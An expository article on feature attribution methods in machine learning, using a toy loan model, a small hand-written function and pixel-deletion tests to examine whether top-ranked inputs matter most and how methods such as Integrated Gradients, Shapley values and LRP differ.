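# Feature attribution as a ranking of inputs, and whether the top-ranked inputs matter most

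## What a feature attribution is and what its ranking claims

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning methods that explain a single prediction of a trained model by giving each part of the input a number that estimates its importance to the model's output. The parts can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. A clinician might use the numbers to check whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and a lender might use them to work out which reasons to give a rejected applicant. Most people read the numbers as a ranking, looking at the parts near the top and ignoring the rest.

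"Feature" here means a part of the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses feature attribution alongside data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, and component attribution, which traces an output to pieces of the model such as neurons.

### From a model to an ordered list

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats a model as a function f that turns an input x, with coordinates x₁, …, xₙ, into a single number f(x). If the model chooses among several classes, f(x) is its raw score for one of them. An attribution is a list of n attribution scores, φ₁ to φₙ, one for each coordinate. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, keep only the order, so their attribution scheme maps an input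 to a permutation of its coordinates, from most to least important. The first k entries are the top-k coordinates and the last k are the bottom-k.

Take an invented loan model with five columns: last month's bank deposits and any one-off bonus among them, both in thousands of dollars; the number of late payments on record; the percentage of the card limit in use; and the salary that the applicant wrote on the form. The model computes

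risk = 5 − deposits + bonus + late payments (counted up to 3) + 0.1 × card use

and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 4. The stated salary does not enter the formula. One applicant has a risk of 5.5, and a typical approved applicant has 2.5. A simple attribution swaps the first applicant's columns, one at a time, for the approved applicant's values and records how far the risk falls. The approved applicant serves as the baseline, the set of values that stands for "this column is absent".

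| Column | Applicant | Baseline | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 5 | 0 | +3 |
| Deposits | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Bonus | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Stated salary | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Card use | 5% | 25% | −2 |

The ranking depends on whether the scores are sorted with their signs or by absolute value. The table sorts them with their signs, which puts card use last, below a column that has no effect, whereas sorting by absolute value would put it second. The signed order suits an applicant who wants to know what counted against her, and the absolute order suits an auditor who wants to know what the model relies on. An input at the bottom of the signed list can still be important, as card use is here, because it took two points off this applicant's risk. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to state whether they display signed or absolute scores.

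Deposits and bonus have the same signed score. The top two inputs by signed score are late payments and one of these, but the scores give no reason to choose one over the other. A permutation can't contain ties, so something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns in the file, has to determine which comes first. Near-ties cause a similar problem when a method estimates its scores from samples. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) attributes the instability of estimated ranks in data with many columns to correlation between columns and to sampling variation.

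Whoever computes the ranking also chooses its units. If the lender treats deposits and bonus as one item, "income", and swaps both together, the risk falls by 2. Ranked separately by absolute value, the two columns tied for third place, but as one item they tie with card use for second. The same happens in images when a method scores patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions over pixels, patches, words and word fragments are not comparable unless the author states how the small units map to the large ones.

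These scores are for one applicant, which makes them a local attribution. Late payments lead her list, but they would score 0 for an applicant who had none. A global ranking covers a whole dataset, commonly by averaging the absolute local scores; *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the mean absolute value of SHAP, a widely used attribution method, as one example. If the scores kept their signs, a column that raises the risk for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half could average out near zero. Even with absolute values, a column that decides a few cases and has no effect on the rest can rank low globally, so a low global rank is a poor guide to what a particular applicant can ignore.

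A score is also less informative about the effect of changing an input than it appears. Sarpong and Commey list as a common misreading the belief that raising an input by one unit changes the prediction by φ units, where φ is the input's score. In the loan model, late payments score 3, but a sixth late payment would add nothing because the model counts at most three.

### The ranking assumption

People who act on a ranking rely on the ranking assumption, which is that coordinates with higher attribution scores matter more to the prediction than those with lower scores. Shah and colleagues stated a version of it for gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each coordinate changes. Their "assumption (A)" is that coordinates with gradients larger in magnitude are more relevant to the prediction than those with smaller ones. They add that several other methods depend, openly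 or tacitly, on a suitably modified version of this assumption.

The assumption covers the bottom of the list as well as the top. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a heat-map over a text as a set of claims about which parts are more relevant than others, and they report two ways researchers test such claims. Researchers erase the most relevant parts and expect the decision to change, or erase the least relevant parts and expect it to stay the same. Anyone who acts on the top inputs depends on the second result too, because focusing on the first three columns leaves less attention for the others.

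A test of only the top-ranked inputs can miss a bad ranking. If a ranking put half of the informative pixels first and the other half last, its top-k would look excellent. Shah and colleagues therefore judged an earlier benchmark, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), insufficient for testing the assumption, because it essentially measures only the top of the ranking. They compared top-k with bottom-k directly.

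US credit law requires a lender that refuses an application to disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids lenders that use a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. When an attribution method supplies the reasons, the notice is a top-k list with a small k, so every input on the list must be a principal reason and no input below the cut may be one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the duty to notify survived a 2026 revision of the regulation.

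Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for such notices. It averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which factors can switch from a reference applicant's values to the real applicant's, and it discloses the factors with the largest averages. They construct a case in which this list misleads. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would remove 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Correcting both listed factors would remove 5.5, while correcting delinquency and card use would remove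 7. An applicant whose card-use figure was a clerical error would have no reason, based on the notice, to check it.

The procedure's arithmetic is correct. The problem arises because the inputs interact, with the effect of card use depending on the length of the credit history. Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified the assumption that inputs contribute independently as a premise behind heat-maps, though they do not endorse it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking inputs by replacing them one at a time does not always solve the problem either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero.

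*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that ranking one instance's inputs by the size of their scores cannot show whether one input is more important than another, and is better suited to showing whether an input is important at all. The paper simulates 20 variables, ten of which affect the outcome, and checks whether those ten rank in the top ten. This weaker reading of the ranking ignores the order within the top ten but still requires the bottom ten to be unimportant.

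### Four meanings of "matters"

So far, the loan example has treated a column as important if removing it changes the output. Researchers also use at least three other meanings. A column can be important because a small change in it changes the output, because a newly trained model could use it to predict the target, or because it is associated with the target in the data. To compare the four meanings, suppose that default in the lender's records depends on steady income, late payments and card use. Deposits are steady income plus random bonuses, and stated salary is close to steady income.

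| Column | Small change moves the output | Removal moves the output | A new model could predict from it | Associated with default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | No | By 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Card use | 0.1 per percentage point | By 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Deposits | 1 per $1,000 | By 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Bonus | 1 per $1,000 | By 1 | Only together with deposits | No |
| Stated salary | No | No | Yes | Yes |

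Late payments rank first by removal but tie for last by small change with a column that the formula doesn't use. Another weakness of the small-change ranking is that it depends on units, which differ between columns in a table. If card use is written as a fraction instead of a percentage, its slope becomes 10 and it moves to first place. The bonus has no association with default, but the model needs it to recover steady income from deposits. The stated salary has no effect in this model but would be useful in a new one.

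Redundant inputs complicate the results of retraining. A new model could predict from deposits, but one trained without them would lose little accuracy because the stated salary carries nearly the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold until the last of a set of interchangeable inputs is removed. They also acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model from the one whose inputs the method ranked.

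The same split between a model and its data occurs with real health records. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on the records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. They computed attributions for those four columns and for body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index scored zero when they filled in absent columns without regard to the known ones. It got a nonzero score when they used the values expected from the known columns, because it correlates with columns in the model.

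Chen and colleagues hold that the right choice depends on the use, and they offer a test for each use. On loan data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they set up to ten of each applicant's columns to the average, in ranked order. Ranking by the first kind of score lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. Arithmetic nearly guarantees that result, since for a linear model this score is the column's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the test removes. The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the second kind of score, averaged by magnitude into a global ranking, recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list. A scientist looking for those genes cares little which of several correlated genes a particular model happened to use. Sometimes only one kind of score is possible.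 *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a system that estimates attributions without access to the model, so they can reflect only the data and the predictions.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even after settling on a meaning of importance, a researcher has no known correct ranking to check an attribution against. Hooker and colleagues note that if people knew what was important to a model, they would not need to estimate it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also find no agreed definition of attribution, and they modify datasets so that the right answer is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that knowing how the data were made is not quite enough, because a model with perfect accuracy may have learned a different rule from the one that produced the labels. For example, one loan model could use deposits and bonus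 while another used the stated salary, and both could make the same predictions on every record. *AttributionLab* therefore designs the network as well as the data, with the drawback that its tests use networks that nobody trained in the ordinary way.

An explanation is faithful, in Sarpong and Commey's survey, to the degree that it reports what the model does rather than what a human would do with the same input. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how well it convinces people. A faithful explanation of the loan model includes the fact that a bonus raised the applicant's risk, which most loan officers would take for a mistake. An explanation that named low salary and late payments would be more plausible but partly false. The CFPB favors faithfulness by requiring lenders to disclose the actual reason for a decision,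 such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit.

An attribution can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey note that a heat-map can perfectly match a human-drawn box around the object in an image while the model relies on something outside the box.

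The remaining tests are run on the model itself, and their results can conflict. For the penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad, an explanation that names one factor passes a sufficiency test, because that factor alone keeps the penalty in place, but fails a removal test, because removing the factor changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues say that such conflicts arise because the claim behind an explanation is left open. People can read the same scores as a forecast of how the output will change, an order of importance, or a selection of inputs. Calling an attribution faithful therefore means little unless it is clear which of these claims is meant.

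*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated family of changes to the input and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. The second condition is hard to meet. One of the most common tests of a ranking covers the pixels ranked most important with grey patches, but an ordinary image classifier has not trained on photographs altered like that.

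## One small function scored by five methods

A function written by hand avoids the difficulty with grey patches, because its formula holds for any input, including one with some coordinates set to zero. With only four inputs it is also possible to check every deletion. Take

f(a, b, c, d) = 3a + bc + 5d

at a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 and d = 0.1. The three terms are 3, 4 and 0.5, so f = 7.5. The baseline is zero for every input, and f is zero there. For now, an input matters if removing it, by setting it to zero, moves the output.

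### How each method computes its scores

The input gradient is the slope of the output in each coordinate, ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the other coordinates held fixed. For f the slopes are 3 for a, 2 for b (the current value of c), 2 for c and 5 for d. They correctly predict the effect of small changes. For example, raising d by 0.01 raises f by 0.05, more than the same change to any other input. In a neural network the gradient takes a single backward pass, which training also uses, so it is one of the fastest scores to compute. Refinements such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, build on it.

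A slope at one point can miss a large effect elsewhere. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, x, whose output rises with x until both reach 1 and then stays at 1. Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero. The loan model's slope was zero at the fifth late payment for the same reason.

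Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which turns a rate into an amount. The scores become 3, 4, 4 and 0.5, and d drops from first place to last because its slope is steep but its value is only 0.1. The method assumes that the current slope holds all the way back to zero. This is true of each input in f but not of x², for which the method gives 18 at x = 3, twice the actual output of 9.

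Occlusion scores each input by f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline), the one-at-a-time swap from the loan example. Removing b or c makes the product zero, so the scores are again 3, 4, 4 and 0.5. They match gradient times input because f is a straight line in each input when the other three are fixed. For x² at x = 3, occlusion gives the correct 9. For images, Sarpong and Commey describe sliding a patch across the picture and recording the change in the prediction at each position.

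Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path from the baseline to the input that has been covered. At α, the value of c is 2α, so the slope in b is also 2α, which averages 1 over the path. Multiplying that average by b's distance from its baseline, 2, gives b a score of 2, and c gets 2 in the same way. The slopes in a and d are constant, so their scores are 3 and 0.5. In the network that flattens out at x = 1, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

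Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with every input at its baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output moves at each switch. An input's score is its average movement over all possible orders. In half the orders b comes before c, so the product is still zero after the switch and b gets nothing. In the other half c is already on and b gets 4. The average is 2 each for b and c, with 3 for a and 0.5 for d. As a formula,

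φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, v(S) is the output with only the inputs in S switched on, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Occlusion keeps just one term of this sum, the one in which every other input is already on.

SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for machine learning models. The methods differ in how they fill in absent inputs, and in Chen and colleagues' mortality data that choice determined whether body mass index scored zero. For a general model, each added input doubles the work of an exact calculation, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. Sampling the orders reduces the work, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network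 for a 100 × 100 image, one for each pixel.

LIME, another common method, runs the model on many copies of the input with random parts removed, then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Sarpong and Commey note that one choice of weights makes these scores equal the Shapley values.

| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum | Order |
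|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 12 | d, a, then b and c tied |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 11.5 | b and c tied, a, d |
| Occlusion | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 11.5 | b and c tied, a, d |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | a, b and c tied, d |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | a, b and c tied, d |

The five methods produce three rankings, all of them correct. Someone deciding which input to measure most precisely should look at d first, because a small error there changes the output most. Someone who can remove only one input and wants the largest drop in the output should choose b or c. Someone dividing the 7.5 among the four inputs can justify giving the largest share to a.

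Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on this function partly by luck. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have left the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, although their paper is about Integrated Gradients.

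### The baseline and the sum property

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline by arguing that people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. They also advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the model's output for the actual input.

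Changing only the baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose the normal value of b is 2, so the baseline is 2 for b and still zero for the other inputs. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values then both give scores of 3, 0, 4 and 0.5, so c moves to the top and b to the bottom. If instead the normal value of d is 1, d scores 5 × (0.1 − 1) = −4.5 and ranks first by absolute value. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a product of two inputs, and they regard both answers as valid because each compares the input with a different baseline.

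Choosing a baseline is harder for photographs. Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so every black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, even if the model recognises a crow by its blackness. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines, including the average image, a blurred copy and an average over many training examples. The average image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey, unlike any photograph in the collection.

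The scores in each of the last two rows of the table add up to 7.5, the output minus the output at the baseline. This is called the sum property, or completeness. Integrated Gradients has it because the small changes along the line add up to the total change. Shapley values have it because the changes from switching the inputs one at a time also add up to that total, whatever the order. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says this property gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick a label.

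The scores from gradient times input and from occlusion each add up to 11.5, because both methods count the product bc twice, once for b and once for c. Sarpong and Commey state that gradient times input has the sum property only for linear functions. That is slightly too strict, because the property also holds for networks of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) whose layers add no constant terms.

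The sum property does not determine the ranking, since scores of 0, 0, 0 and 7.5 would also add up correctly. Even with a sensible procedure, the scores can depend on the order in which inputs are switched on. Switching b on before c gives all 4 units of the product to c, while switching c on first gives them all to b, and the total is 7.5 either way. The scores also don't necessarily match the effect of removing an input. Removing b lowers the output by 4, even when its score is 2.

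### Deleting more than one input

A deletion test on f can cover every possible set of inputs. The table lists the sets whose removal reduces f's output the most and the least.

| Inputs removed | Largest loss | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | b or c: 4 | d: 0.5 |
| Two | a with either b or c: 7 | a and d: 3.5 |
| Three | a and d with either b or c: 7.5 | b, c and d: 4.5 |

Occlusion ranks single deletions correctly because it scores each input by deleting it. Removing b lowers the output by 4, and removing a lowers it by 3. But occlusion's top two inputs are b and c, and removing both still lowers the output by only 4, because their product is already zero once one of them is gone. Removing a and b lowers it by 7. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values rank a first, with b and c tied behind it, so they identify the right pair to remove but the wrong single input. The gradient does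 worst. It ranks d first, although removing d lowers the output least, and its top two inputs are also the pair whose removal lowers the output least.

The order b, a, d, c does pass the test from the top at every length. Removing its first input, first two or first three lowers the output at least as much as removing any other set of the same size. But it places c last, even though removing c alone lowers the output by 4, as much as removing b. An auditor who read the list from the bottom would dismiss one of the two inputs whose individual removal lowers the output most.

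No ranking of the inputs can put the least important ones at the bottom for every number of deletions. The single deletion that changes the output least is d, the pair is a and d, and the three are b, c and d. A ranking's bottom three inputs must include its bottom two, but a is in the pair and not in the three. This is a property of the function, so a better attribution method could not fix it.

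The product bc causes this. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction among a set of inputs as a function that can't be written as a sum of parts that each leave out one member of the set. The terms 3a and 5d form such a sum, but bc can't be split into a part without b and a part without c. If f had no interactions, removing several inputs would change f by the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. Occlusion's signed order would then be right for sets of every size, at both the top and the bottom of the list.

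Redundancy is an interaction too, and it does its damage at the bottom. Take

g(a, b, c) = max(a, b) + 0.5c

at a = b = c = 1, where g = 1.5. As with the penalty that either of two bad factors triggers, removing a or b alone changes nothing, so occlusion scores both at 0 and c at 0.5. Someone who used these scores to discard the two "unimportant" inputs would lose 1, twice the cost of removing c. The scores add up to 0.5, a third of the output, whereas for the product they added up to too much.

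Shapley values avoid the false zeros in g. In any order, whichever of a and b comes first gets the full 1, so each averages 0.5, and so does c. This three-way tie doesn't help in choosing which input to remove, because removing c alone lowers the output by 0.5 while removing a alone doesn't change it. With Integrated Gradients, the scores for a and b depend on which slope the software returns at a kink, because a and b are equal all along the straight line and max(a, b) has a kink wherever they are equal.

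### The two best measurements and the best two

Statisticians met this problem decades earlier, when choosing which measurements to take for diagnosis or classification. They considered a measurement important if a classifier built with it made fewer errors than one built without it. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012) review the early results in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, where they choose clinical signs for diagnosing scrapie, a disease of sheep. Elashoff and colleagues had shown that the two best individual features need not form the best pair. Toussaint then showed that the single best feature may not even be in the best pair. In both cases the features were independent within each class, so correlation was not the cause.

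Thomas Cover's 1974 paper, *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*, added a case in which the best pair is the worse measurement taken twice. In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have a disease. Test A is right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. Test B never flags a healthy patient but detects only 55% of the sick. Used once, A is wrong for 20% of patients and B for 22.5%, so A is the better test.

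If the doctor can use two tests, repeating A doesn't help, because the doctor has to guess whenever the two results disagree, and the error rate stays at 20%. Using each test once lowers it to 14.5%. Repeating B gives the wrong answer only for sick patients it misses both times, about 20% of the sick and 10% of all patients. The best pair is therefore two B tests, even though the repeated tests err independently.

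In an example from Kuncheva and colleagues, a vet who guesses from the base rates alone is wrong 30% of the time. Knowing one sign reduces the error by 8 percentage points, and knowing another reduces it by 6. But once the vet knows the first sign, the second reduces the error by a further 9.7 points, more than either does alone. They also show that a sign with no value in a particular case can become useful once another sign is in the set. They conclude that a "league table" of features makes sense only if each feature is judged by what it adds to those already chosen.

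The same can happen with continuous measurements. Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* presents two variables that each have almost no correlation with the target but together predict it perfectly. Company profit is a familiar example. Among companies of very different sizes, revenue or costs alone may predict profit poorly, but revenue minus costs equals profit.

Recomputing the scores after each removal follows the cumulative advice and fixes the problem for g, but not for f. In g, b's occlusion score rises from 0 to 1 once a is gone, so nobody would discard b next. In f, removing the lowest-scoring remaining input each time takes out d, then a, then either b or c, which changes f by a total of 7.5. Removing b, c and d changes it by only 4.5.

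In 1977 Cover and Jan Van Campenhout proved that sets of measurements can come in any order of lowest achievable error, even when the measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution. The only constraint is that adding a measurement to a set never raises that error. A method that ranks measurements one by one therefore cannot guarantee the best set of k. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, prove the same ordering result for discrete features with any fixed number of possible values. They add that a search which skips some sets of size k can miss the best by an arbitrarily wide margin. To guarantee the best 10 features out of 100, a search would have to compare about 17 trillion sets.

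These theorems show what can happen in some dataset but don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary ones. Kuncheva and colleagues still chose to add one sign at a time because earlier studies had found such procedures simple and reasonably accurate.

Peña and Nilsson also show that the problem is easier when k is not fixed. To find the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together, one can leave out each feature in turn and keep those whose absence raises the error. This is much like occlusion, and it gives the right answer provided that every combination of feature values can occur and the most likely class is never tied. The first condition excludes exact copies. If a and b in g were always equal in the data, leaving out either one alone would not raise the error, so the procedure would wrongly drop both. The procedure also needs the true probabilities, or a large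 enough sample to approximate them. The set it finds preserves only the predicted class, so it omits any feature that changes the model's confidence without changing its answer.

### Scores for groups of inputs

If single scores cannot describe an interaction, we can score the interaction itself. For f, this means treating bc as one item worth 4, ahead of a with 3 and d with 0.5. Removing the first item lowers f by 4, removing the first two lowers it by 7, and removing all three lowers it by 7.5. The items do not interact with each other, so the ranking is correct whether we remove them from the top or from the bottom.

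Game theory has a general version of this calculation, the Harsanyi dividend, which Mehrotra and colleagues draw on. The dividend of a set T is the part of the output that appears only when all its members are on:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over every subset S of T

In the function f, the dividend of the pair b and c is v(b, c) − v(b) − v(c) + v(neither) = 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. The only other nonzero dividends are 3 for a and 0.5 for d. In g, a and b have dividends of 1 each, and the pair has −1 because having both is no better than having one. Removing any group of inputs lowers v by the sum of the dividends of all the sets that include at least one of them. Removing a from g lowers v by 1 − 1 = 0, and removing both a and b lowers it by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

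Shapley values divide each dividend equally among the members of its set, so b and c get 2 each. The resulting scores don't show which inputs interact. The function 3a + 2b + 2c + 5d, which has no interactions, has the same Shapley values and Integrated Gradients scores as f at this input, but removing a and b lowers its output by 5, compared with 7 for f.

The dividends keep this information, but there is one for every group of inputs. Four inputs have 15 possible groups, and 20 inputs have over a million. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which limits the groups to a chosen size, but a 100 × 100 image still has about 50 million pairs of pixels, far too many for a person to read.

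*H-Sets* tries to find a few useful groups of pixels without checking every possible group. A separate segmentation model marks out regions of the image so that the groups stay within recognisable parts of it. Mehrotra and colleagues start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region and use the Hessian to look for other pixels that interact with it. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which show how the slope in one pixel changes as another pixel changes. For f, the entry for b and c is 1 and the entries for all other pairs are 0. The search adds strongly interacting pixels until the group reaches a size limit. The method normally returns five groups.

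Each group then gets a score based on the slope in the direction of all its pixels together, averaged along the line from the baseline and combined over 50 to 100 random subsets of the group. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. They use it only to find groups, not to score them, because second derivatives, like slopes, can vanish where the output has flattened out. On photographs of everyday objects and birds, they report that their maps mark fewer pixels and are more faithful than those of earlier interaction methods.

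The method is better suited to products like bc than to redundancy. Its search keeps pairs whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, but that derivative is negative for a smoothed version of max(a, b), so a positive threshold would exclude the pair. Mehrotra and colleagues also require that merging two separate groups give a score at least as large as the sum of their individual scores. In g, a and b each supply 1 alone and also supply 1 together, so no scores that satisfy the requirement can match all three values.

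## Deleting pixels from the top of the ranking and from the bottom

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, so we can't check every set of deletions as we could for f. The deletion test checks only the sets produced by deleting pixels in the order of the attribution ranking. The model stays fixed, and a pixel again matters if replacing it changes the output.

A researcher computes the attribution scores for one image and sorts the pixels by score. She replaces the top pixel, or a small patch, with a neutral value such as grey, runs the classifier again and records the probability of the original class. She repeats this down the ranking, leaving the earlier replacements in place. The recorded probabilities form a curve, and the area under or over it summarizes the result in one number. If the top-ranked pixels matter most, the curve should drop steeply at the start.

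### Pixel flipping and the area over the curve

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) ran one of the first pixel-deletion tests in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, to check the method named in the title. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share of the output, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. This alone doesn't make the scores meaningful, since Bach and colleagues construct a rule that keeps the total but gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction.

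Their test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either black or white, so "flipping" a pixel means swapping one for the other. On about 2,000 threes and fours, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the score for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping the pixels with scores closest to zero made it fall very slowly. Some of the highest-scoring pixels were blank, such as those in the gap on the left of a 3, which distinguishes it from an 8. Flipping the top-ranked pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that digits suit their method, and that photographs have no equivalent of a flip. Covering part of a photograph with a grey box can hide a flower, but it changes little if that part is already grey, like a road or a koala's fur.

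Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by filling patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, summed over k = 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. AOPC is the average drop in score over the course of the replacements, so a larger value means the score falls more steeply.

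On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP had the largest AOPC. Deconvolution, which runs the network's filters in reverse, came second, and the size of the input gradient came last. On one collection of scenes, ranking pixels by gradient did worse than ordering them at random. Samek and colleagues suggest this happened because the classifier had been trained on a different collection, so its gradients were unreliable on these images.

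They replaced 100 patches, or 15.7% of each image, so the comparison tests only the top of the ranking. Two rankings with the same first 100 patches in the same order would get the same AOPC, even if they ordered the other 84% of the image differently.

### Most relevant first and least relevant first

In an appendix, Samek and colleagues define the reverse procedure, which replaces the least relevant patches first. The class score should stay high until only the important patches remain, so a small AOPC is better. They also propose measuring the area between the two curves, which is the AOPC from the top minus the AOPC from the bottom.

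The function f shows why both orders are necessary. As before, deleting an input means setting it to zero, and L is 4. For the order a, b, c, d, deleting from the top lowers f from 7.5 to 4.5, then to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The losses, including the zero loss at the start, are 0, 3, 7, 7 and 7.5, which average 4.9.

| Ranking | f, deleting from the top | AOPC | f, deleting from the bottom | AOPC | Difference |
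|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (Integrated Gradients, Shapley values) | 7.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 4.9 | 7.5, 7, 3, 3, 0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| b, c, a, d (occlusion) | 7.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 4.5 | 7.5, 7, 4, 0, 0 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| b, a, d, c | 7.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 5.2 | 7.5, 3.5, 3, 0, 0 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| d, a, b, c (input gradient) | 7.5, 7, 4, 0, 0 | 3.8 | 7.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 4.5 | −0.7 |

The order b, a, d, c is right from the top at every length but puts c last. It has the best possible AOPC when deletion starts from the top, so a researcher who ran only that test would choose it, but it has the worst AOPC in the table when deletion starts from the bottom.

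*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two scores that are now widely used. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's probability for the predicted class as pixels are removed, most important first, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

Insertion restores the top-ranked pixels first, but it also tests the bottom of the ranking, because when the top 30% of the pixels are back, the bottom 70% are still missing. If insertion and deletion used the same replacement for missing pixels, the insertion curve would be the curve for deleting the least relevant pixels first, read backwards. But Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion, so their two scores differ in the replacement as well as in the order.

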